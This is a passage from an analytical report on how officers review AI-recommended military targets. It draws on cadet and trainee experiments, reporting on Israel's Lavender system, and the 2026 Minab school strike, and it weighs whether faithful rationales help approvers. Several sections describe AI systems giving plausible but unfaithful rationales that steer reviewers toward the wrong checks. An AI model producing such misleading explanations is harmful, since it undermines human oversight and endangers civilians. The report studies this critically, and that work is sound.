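Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine. Civilians hardly reacted to either the testing or the type of adviser. Cadets were also less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, which is barely above chance. But the difference in following wrong advice remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The researchers suggest military training as the reason but accept that they cannot prove it.

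The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call such rejection algorithm aversion and conclude that it is far more common than automation bias in both groups. However, they counted only a switch of answer as following advice, and the number of rounds suggests that they included rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 rounds if none were excluded, and the paper's table has 516.

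A cadet who correctly identified a hostile aircraft and then got the same answer from the AI had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected right advice. The AI's advice was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they had already been right in roughly 200 of those rounds, which would leave only about 30 real rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, but counting agreement as rejection looks like a bigger problem. Their result on wrong advice is more reliable, because a cadet could switch to a wrong answer only after first giving the right one.

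The advice came without a rationale. Participants read that an analyst or an algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly, and how far the adviser's testing had progressed, but not which feature of the wing or tail had led to that conclusion. The experiment therefore measures trust in a stated test record. Considering that record is generally sensible, but here it could not have made anyone more accurate, because the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one. The cadets had to take the researchers' word for the testing, and an officer who reads a similar statement from a vendor might have to do the same.

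More experienced officers may behave differently, and the paper recommends testing them, along with non-commissioned officers and members of other services. It is also easier to check an aircraft's identity against a picture than to check a claim about who uses a building.

Algorithm aversion leads to fewer strikes only when the machine recommends a strike. Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting it, as one historical case in the paper shows. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

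### Trainees who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in Australia in charge of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The trainees could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking, but had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

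In one set of clips the person wore military or civilian clothes and carried a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of commercial object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In the first set, trainees made the correct decision much less often when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The article reports its results as coefficients. If these come from a logit, the usual model for such choices, they imply that in the clearer footage trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle and 29% when he had a camera, meaning that they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels therefore had room to improve the trainees' decisions, but did not noticeably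 do so.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored the labels altogether. People may also trust their own eyes over a machine's interpretation of what they see. The study had only 81 participants, and the margins of error on the label estimates are wide, so a moderate effect could also have gone undetected.

A target approver has less opportunity to rely on direct perception than the trainees, who could see the camera feed. An officer reading a file about a building 100 kilometers away sees an image that someone else selected, often with the software's box already around the building. The Australian result probably applies better to soldiers at the front who look at the same scene as the software than to officers at a headquarters.

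None of these experiments tested the main danger from preference training, which is a well-written rationale for a wrong target. The Israeli participants apparently saw source data, the cadets saw a line about testing, and the Australian trainees saw labels of one or two words. The evidence that fluent reasons make people accept more mistakes comes from the civilian studies described earlier, but the same effect could occur in soldiers who distrust machines in general.

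### What reviewers of Lavender's targets reportedly checked

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of officers approving machine-generated targets in large numbers. The Israeli military (IDF) used a system called the Gospel to propose targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers, and one called Lavender to rate how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The magazine +972 revealed Lavender in April 2024. According to the summary of that report in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, Lavender selected over 30,000 people with minimal human input, and soldiers disregarded its 10% false positive rate. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, puts the number above 37,000 and cites reports that many operators approved a suggestion in as little as 20 seconds.

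The Washington Post published a longer investigation in December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Lavender gave each person a percentage score, which could rise if the person was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be confirmed by two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people familiar with the work said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

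Checking a person's sex would catch very few of Lavender's mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the people it flagged were not militants, that all the real militants were men, and that one in ten of the people flagged by mistake was a woman. The last figure is invented. A reviewer could do this check in 20 seconds and would reject about one name in a hundred, which would raise the share of correct entries from 90% to about 91%.

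The score is a particularly thin rationale because it gives the approver a number but no fact to verify. Analysts could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders could not tell from their reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, adding that the person preparing the report may not have known either.

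Someone must also choose the score above which a person is treated as a target. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British officer with Israeli military connections as saying that target officers apparently accepted a probability of about 80% that a person was a militant. If the scores were accurate, one in five people rated at exactly 80% would not be a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defense think tank, makes the general point that a high threshold reduces the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could amount to an indiscriminate campaign. A reviewer who correctly applied an 80% cutoff would still approve many people who were not militants.

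### The dispute over the 20 seconds

The IDF rejects much of this account. Its latest replies are about *NAZA*, a documentary released in September 2026 and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors say in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One director, Yuval Abraham, wrote +972's first report on Lavender.

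*NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the IDF maintains that AI never independently selected targets and that Lavender is a database for intelligence analysis, not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF argues that the interviewees usually saw only the early intelligence stages, before other staff plan the strike, lawyers review it and commanders approve or reject it. It also denies using fixed limits, such as 20 civilians for a junior Hamas member. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

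Some of this reply is consistent with the soldiers' accounts. Lavender could be a database, and a person could approve every strike, even if the approval took 20 seconds. The argument about later stages is stronger, because an intelligence analyst may not know what a lawyer did with the file afterward. But a lawyer who weighs the expected civilian deaths against the military value of killing a man may rely on the file to establish that he is a militant. If nobody verified this at the intelligence stage, a careful legal review might not catch a mistake. At least one of the officers whom Abraham and Szor interviewed also seems to have worked at a later stage, because he says he gave the clearance to bomb.

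Kahn and colleagues dispute the 20-second figure on other grounds. In a footnote, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, in which vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours.

That range contradicts the idea that every check took seconds. But the same investigation includes the soldier who described attacks with no confirmation, and the source who said that only the target's sex mattered at certain times. The range therefore limits the first account to some units and periods rather than refuting it. The times may also describe different tasks, since an analyst could spend an hour preparing a file that an officer then approved in 20 seconds.

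A rough calculation suggests that a staff shortage alone did not force such quick checks. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock early in the war. Spending three minutes on each of 37,000 people would take 1,850 hours, or about six hours per soldier. Spending an hour on each would take about 123 hours per soldier, or about ten 12-hour shifts. The same staff also had to vet the Gospel's targets, and gathering a second source takes longer than reading a file. Still, the brief checks look more like a choice about how quickly to fill the list than an unavoidable result of its length.

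Commanders were under pressure to strike more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. That is more than the 340 a day an official later gave for American forces using Maven.

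### Why experiments and field reports might differ

Officers can be averse to algorithms only if they know that an algorithm is advising them. In *Black Box Warfare* and at West Point, the researchers made the source of the advice clear because they wanted to compare reactions to different sources. The senior Israeli commanders in the Post's account could not tell which intelligence came from an algorithm, so even one who strongly distrusted machines would have treated Lavender's output like any other intelligence. The Israeli experiment may therefore describe the officers' attitudes correctly without predicting what they did.

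Reviewers' orders may explain their mistakes better than their attitudes toward the software do. If a commander tells reviewers to confirm only that a target is male, they can approve many wrong targets without having any special faith in the software. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction. If standard procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with a bias in the person at the screen. On this reading, the reports about Lavender are poor evidence of automation bias, even if they are entirely accurate. Training reviewers to be more skeptical would then achieve little unless the orders changed.

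The participants also had almost nothing at stake. A cadet's mistake about an aircraft on a screen killed nobody, and nobody was under pressure from a prime minister to produce more targets. People who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would in a war, as a reader on Schneier's blog suggests. Given the link between vengefulness and approval of simulated strikes, soldiers whose army had just suffered the attack of October 7, 2023, might well approve more strikes than they would in calmer times.

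An experiment is also too short for habits to form. The cadets saw 10 aircraft, and the Australian trainees saw 12 clips. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' AI adviser was wrong about half the time, although they didn't learn this from feedback after the practice rounds. If Lavender was wrong only 10% of the time, reviewers in Gaza would have had much more reason to relax than the cadets did.

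Experimenters also choose the cases that participants judge, while in the field software does much of the choosing before an approver sees anything. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach the commander. An officer could examine every nomination carefully without learning which other buildings or people the software had passed over. Shereshevsky worries about the number of targets. In his illustration, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system 50 a day. Commanders have traditionally refrained from attacking some lawful targets, partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. An army could reject a larger share of the machine's nominations than of its analysts' and still carry out many more strikes.

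Most sources for the field evidence are anonymous, and soldiers who were disturbed by what they saw may be more likely to talk to a journalist. We cannot tell from phrases like "in some cases" and "at certain times" whether careless approval affected 1% of strikes or half of them. The IDF has its own reasons to present the process as careful. The experiments provide measured rates, but for tasks very different from killing someone in his home.

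Records from the war could settle much of the dispute. For each person Lavender flagged, the IDF presumably knows whether a reviewer rejected the name, and it may know how long the review took and what evidence the file contained. A high rejection rate would count against the claim that officers approved almost everything, but it would not prove that they reviewed the names well, because rejecting names at random would also produce a high rate. To judge how well they reviewed the names, someone would have to find out who the rejected and approved people were, and in many cases the strike has destroyed the evidence.

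## The Minab school strike and reasons that rest on a false record

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had been a school for about ten years, but US databases still listed it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The hypothetical ambulance station earlier in this report involved the same mistake.

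### The strike, its toll and the unpublished findings

Accounts of the attack differ on how many missiles hit the compound and when. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting it by about 10:45 a.m. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles and quotes an injured teacher who put the first at about 11:16. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

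The published death tolls also differ:

- Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. Some reports treat this as the total, while Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults.
- The prosecutor of Minab County lowered the total from 168 to 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Airwars. O'Connor uses these figures for the total and the children.
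- Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, in a count last updated in October.
- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead on March 11.

The counts by the prosecutor and Airwars deserve the most weight because they rest on identified victims, and they nearly agree.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, O'Connor reports. Cohen's sources said investigators had submitted their report to Central Command in April. A US official told Cohen that the report was delayed because investigators needed to look further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Associated Press notes in its reconstruction of the Minab attack, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer), that the Defense Department took responsibility and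 gave details less than a month after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. The head of Central Command has testified only that the Minab attack "correlated" with American strikes. Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from satellite images and unnamed officials.

### How the building kept its military label

In 2013 the school's building was part of the naval compound. According to Just Security, over the next three years a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation but had its own website and was active on social media. A satellite image from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the yard.

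None of this changed the entry in the target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. According to The New York Times, one reason the entry was neglected is that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

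At least one analyst had noticed the change. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst flagged the site in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

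The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The no-strike list, a separate safeguard, was known to be out of date, according to Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for civilian protection. He told the Associated Press that cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating the list.

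### The warnings and the approval

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence before approving the strikes. The warnings were built into the military's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), the fullest retelling, says that both MIDB and MARS clearly indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Three sources said that the commanders went ahead out of "expediency".

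Those sources also described heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added to the workload by putting hundreds of locations on potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. In response, analysts first updated the entries for targets that seemed most threatening to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority entries alone, and some of these, including the school's, relied on information about ten years old.

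These warnings concerned the age of the records. The commanders seem to have known that many entries were old, but none of the accounts shows that they knew this building was a school. The analyst's note identified the change, but it was apparently in another tool and never reached them.

The approval is harder to reconstruct. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process for a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and human reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison for the Minab target. The Decoder mentions another, optional check called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying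 intelligence. It is also unclear whether Central Command used it, though a former intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

None of these accounts identifies the target approver or describes the file that the approver saw.

### Maven's disputed role

Reports agree that US forces used Maven in the opening attack, but not on whether Maven picked out the school. O'Connor lists the school among the sites in a bombardment that Maven "made possible". heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports growing signs that target selection relied on Maven, but says a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased investigation. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the investigation blamed a chain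 of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Albergotti's sources instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought the naval compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Officials quoted in March also thought an AI tool was unlikely to be the cause. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

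These positions can be reconciled. A person could have classified the building correctly years ago, other people could have failed to update the entry, and Maven could then have carried the old label into a strike plan faster than anyone could check it. In that case, Palantir could fairly say that its software processed the data as designed. Just Security argues that if Maven used the old labels without verifying them, it did not create the error but may have "laundered" it by making it look like the product of analysis. That remains a hypothesis. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times and Defense One describe a more limited role for Claude.

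Nobody has so far published or publicly described a machine-written rationale for this target. One could exist, since Albergotti reports that language models in Maven summarize documents.

### What a faithful rationale would have said

Suppose Maven did propose the site because of its label and had to give a reason. A faithful rationale would have been something like "The database lists this as a military facility." That would have accurately stated the basis of the recommendation, even though the building was a school.

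The system would also have passed a test that deleted the label and reran the file. A vendor's high faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that the system will avoid a strike like this one.

"This is a military facility" names the same input as "The database lists this as a military facility," but it presents a database entry as a fact about the building. The second wording at least shows a careful reader that there is an entry to question. A language model that condenses a long file could easily drop the mention of the database, particularly if its training favored short, confident text.

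Neither version would have mentioned the analyst's note, the school's website or the people in the yard, because there is no sign that the software used them. To include them, someone would have had to give the system more sources, and it might then not have nominated the school.

An unfaithful rationale citing activity at the naval installation next door could have been more convincing, but it would have led the reviewer to check the wrong things, as in the command post example. Although the faithful sentence is less detailed, it directs the reviewer to the incorrect label.

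Even then, the reviewer has to check the label against a source outside the database, because opening the database would only confirm that it listed a military facility. The evidence that the label was wrong was in newer images and public sources. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

### How errors pass into faithful explanations

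The same reasoning applies to other kinds of errors. Software reaches a recommendation by taking in information, interpreting it and drawing a conclusion. A faithful rationale describes those steps as they happened, so if one of them is wrong, the rationale includes the error. The table gives three examples in which software mistakenly nominates a school as a target. The first resembles the Minab case, and the other two are invented.

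| Error | A faithful rationale | The facts | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | "The database lists the building as part of the base." | The base gave up the building years ago. | The date of the entry and a newer image |
| Misread image | "The image shows a helicopter pad in the yard." | The markings belong to a sports field. | The image itself |
| Bad inference | "The building is 100 yards from the base, so it is probably part of it." | A wall separates the two. | The weakness of the argument, or a map |

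A faithful rationale helps in all three cases, but not equally. An approver can spot the bad inference from the rationale alone, because many buildings near a base have nothing to do with it. To find the misread image, someone who knows what a helicopter pad looks like has to check the picture. The old record is the hardest to catch, because the statement "the database lists the building as part of the base" has no visible flaw. So a faithful rationale is probably least useful against the kind of error that occurred at Minab.

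The rationale can still be faithful when the record behind it is false. An approver who accepts a recommendation because its basis sounds reasonable makes the mistake of assuming that the record is true because the software relied on it. Wording the rationale more cautiously would not correct the database.

A faithful explanation can also show that several apparent confirmations come from one source. Suppose five people review a wrongly labeled building. If they work from independent evidence and each has an even chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If they all consult the same wrong database entry, they have no evidence of the mistake and will miss it every time, though the file may look just as thorough.

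Something close to the second case seems to have happened at Minab, where staff repeatedly checked the building against a record that nobody corrected. Just Security argues that a lawyer relying on the same classification would not have discovered the error either. A rationale that traced each confirmation back to its origin would have shown how little evidence there was. But it would have had to cover the earlier human reviews as well as the software, which is much broader than what researchers usually mean by a faithful explanation.

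### Using faithful reasons to decide what to check

When a system makes many nominations, faithful rationales could help a headquarters decide which ones to check. In another invented example, a system makes 1,000 nominations, and checking each against current imagery takes half an hour, or 500 hours in total. A search by date finds 300 that include a record more than five years old, and checking only those would take 150 hours.

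But recent evidence would support 250 of the 300 nominations without the old record, and only the other 50 depend on it. If the rationales faithfully report which inputs were decisive, staff can start with those 50, which would take 25 hours of work, or about two hours for a team of 12. If the rationales are unfaithful, staff could easily check the wrong 50.

The other 250 are not necessarily safe, because the method only sets an order for checking, and recent evidence can mislead too, as the radio traffic at the ambulance station did. Analysts before the Iran war also had to set an order, and they reportedly started with the targets that most threatened American forces. That made sense for protecting troops, but it gave the least attention to places like the school, where a mistake could kill many civilians.

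Explanations could also help after a strike by showing which other nominations depended on the same kind of record. The immediate cause at Minab was simple enough that nobody needed a machine to explain it. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days, because it was "obviously old info". But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted the material from interviews with service members to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. They also said the military never ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

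Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks, and that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterward. The mistake is an old one, and Just Security compares it to the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly relied on an outdated map.

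### Whether disclosing the record's age would have been enough

A supporter of faithful explanations could object that "The database lists this as a military facility" is an unfairly weak example. A better rationale would have added that the entry was about ten years old and that nobody had confirmed it since. Developers could require these details even if the software never used the date to produce its recommendation. An approver who read them would surely have asked for a new image.

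The reported warnings are evidence against that last step. The warnings were that the target information was old and that staff had to update it before use, but commanders went ahead anyway. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders already knew what a better rationale would have told them.

The comparison isn't exact, though, because a warning about Iranian targets in general doesn't identify the bad ones, and people soon learn to ignore an alert that appears on everything. A sentence in one file, about one building, might have been harder to dismiss. It would have been harder still if it had read "This nomination depends entirely on a ten-year-old entry, and the site now has a playground". But the playground comes from another source, and mentioning it would have made most of the difference. With the age alone, the approver would have faced many files with similar sentences and the same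 demand for targets. The published accounts don't give the exact wording of the warnings or say how often they appeared, so we can't rule out that a more specific one would have worked.

Disclosure can change a decision only if someone has time to respond to it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and analysts had already run out of time to refresh the list. But the school was a fixed building, and analysts had reportedly ranked it low because it posed little immediate threat. It is hard to see why a building that was not urgent enough to check before the war had to be hit on the first day. Even by the military's own ranking, postponing the strike would have carried little risk.

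The approver also needs to be able to find newer evidence. At Minab there was plenty, but it was scattered among commercial satellite images, the open internet and a note in an unconnected tool. For a site whose use leaves no visible trace, such as an office inside an ordinary apartment block, there might be none. An approver who was told the record's age would then have to choose between striking on old intelligence and not striking.

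Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already required those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this rule as binding customary law. If attackers are in doubt about a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. American doctrine separately requires current data on targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

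The commanders could apparently bypass the warnings and still approve the strikes. A duty is more likely to affect the decision if someone has to refuse a target until the check is complete, or at least sign a statement that they are proceeding without it. Disclosure can support this by leaving a record. According to Just Security, a case against commanders for failing to control their forces would be unlikely to succeed without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. A file that gives the age of the decisive label in its rationale and shows who opened it would provide part of that evidence. It would also give approvers a selfish reason to take the label's age seriously.

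### Changes to targeting since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

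Open-source information is the most relevant to the failure at Minab, because it could have put the school's website or the playground in the same file as the old label. An inconsistency flag is more specific than a general warning about age, but its effect will depend on whether an approver can override it as easily as commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. The stricter refresh procedures could matter more, but the public description doesn't cover what happens to a target that staff have not refreshed in time.

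Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer drops the target, the old entry can remain and reappear in a later plan or another system. A person still has to change the record, and nobody did so after the analyst's note in 2019.

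## Three proposals for what to show the approver

Writers on military AI have proposed three remedies broader than the changes made to Maven since the Minab strike. The Pentagon could require systems that explain their recommendations, have specialists examine the model's internal activity, or show approvers how the system performed in tests and treat its stated reasons as guesses.

### Requiring explainable systems

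*Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), a Lieber Institute essay by Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, sets out the legal case for explainability. Sullivan distinguishes three causes of opacity: secrecy, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how neural networks work and how people think. Military systems will probably suffer from all three. The mismatch worries him most, because even an expert with full access could not turn millions of calculations into reasons a person would recognize.

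He bases his argument on three rules of the law of armed conflict:

- Distinction requires attackers to use reasonable judgment to tell military targets from civilians. A US naval handbook asks forces to make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, using all the relevant facts available. That is difficult if the software doesn't reveal the facts behind its output.
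- Proportionality requires them to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Germany has said that no abstract calculation of that advantage is possible. If software has already done the weighing, the commander may lose control of the judgment without knowing it.
- Precautions include verifying that the target is a military objective. Sullivan thinks this is hard for a commander who knows neither the information behind a nomination nor how the software weighed it.

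The argument is strong because the law gives these judgments to a person, who cannot assess reasons that the software does not show. But Sullivan asks for both the information behind a nomination and an account of how much each source counted. A list of sources would supply the first, and an officer could check it even if the accompanying rationale were unfaithful. Only a faithful explanation would supply the second. In the command post example, the rationale cites radio traffic and vehicles, which are real items the officer can check, but it does not show that the old label decided the outcome.

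Whether a requirement would exclude such a rationale depends on its wording. Explainability was once prominent in official texts. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program on explainable AI, and NATO's first AI strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle. Sullivan finds that later texts give it less emphasis. NATO's revised strategy reaffirms the principles but sets no goals for explainability. The legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, does not mention explainability.

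US weapons policy does not fill the gap. In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University essay, Annett finds that Directive 3000.09 leaves open whether and how people should stay involved as systems become more autonomous. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways observed, the directive also doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations. The table compares each text, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways's own proposal, on the same question.

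| Text | What it asks for | Would a merely plausible rationale satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's first AI strategy | Systems that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Probably, since a clear but inaccurate rationale is easy to understand and the phrase sets no test of accuracy |
| The 2023 Political Declaration | "Transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Yes, because this wording concerns how developers build the system and not its reasons for a particular output |
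| Directive 3000.09 | Rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes for software that only recommends, which would not need a rationale at all |
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Everything feasible to verify the target | No, because verification takes evidence about the building |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal | "Faithful and human-readable reasoning traces" | No, provided that someone tests for faithfulness |

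The Declaration does recognize part of the problem, since it refers to bias in how people use military AI, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. That bias is a reason to worry about convincing rationales, but the Declaration doesn't prohibit them.

A buyer could close much of the gap by specifying a test instead of just requiring that the system be "explainable". The contract could require the vendor to show that rationales name the input that decided the nomination, using files the military has chosen and reruns with inputs removed. This requirement would be more difficult to write, but vendors would find it much harder to satisfy with fluent text.

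### Whether explanations help operators or engineers

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that even a faithful explanation may be of little use to the person at the screen. On this view, explainability mainly helps the engineers who design a system and troubleshoot its mistakes, because knowing why it misread a target lets them fix the training. An operator in combat needs to know when the system works and when it doesn't, and can learn that without knowing why.

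One of his examples is an image classifier shown a picture of a dog. A heatmap marks the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and a second marks the evidence for a transverse flute. The two heatmaps are almost identical. An operator who saw only the husky heatmap would probably take it as a sensible reason for the answer.

A short explanation leaves out subtle factors that may have caused a mistake, while a detailed one can be too long to read under time pressure or may require a computer scientist's training to understand. Wood also fears that explanations will become a "check box". Commanders might assume that anyone can run an explainable system, or that training on one system prepares people for another. They might then neglect long practice with a particular system, which he considers more important.

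These are good objections to explanations for someone who must stop a weapon within seconds, but they apply less well to a planned strike on a building that has been in a database for eight years. The approver of such a strike can read two sentences and order a new image, if the headquarters allows time. Wood also assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if they miss real targets as a result. The reports about Lavender describe a much more permissive threshold. When developers or commanders have set the software to produce many targets, it is more important that the approver has a way to find the poorly supported ones.

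### The comparison with human explanations

People don't always know why they decided something either, so an explainability requirement could hold software to a standard that officers fail to meet. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) collects psychological experiments on this point. In one, students memorized pairs of words, and those whose pairs included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Asked why, they said they liked the box or their mothers used it, and nobody mentioned the words.

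This is a hidden-cue test on people, with much the same result as the tests on language models. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs and then explained their choice. The experimenter sometimes swapped the photographs before they explained. People noticed only 25% of the swaps, and those who missed a swap readily explained why they had preferred the woman they had rejected. People explain their choices more accurately when an influence was noticeable and they find it plausible that it affected them.

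Kovite, a military lawyer in the Army Reserve, thinks that if researchers can build software that explains itself accurately, commanders could understand its mistakes better than those of their subordinates. She describes the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Someone in the aircraft asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning.

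That prediction looks too hopeful now. A system that nominates a building because a database lists it as military, then confirms the nomination by consulting the same database, has made nearly the same mistake. Machines do offer repeatability. Researchers can run the same model on the same file a hundred times with the label and a hundred times without it, which they can't do with an officer, who remembers the file after the first reading.

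Human unreliability is therefore a better reason to apply similar checks to people and machines than to accept a machine's explanation of how it reached a recommendation. Checks on the model also matter because its blind spot can affect every file in the system, while an analyst's affects only the files that analyst handles.

### Examining the model's internal activity

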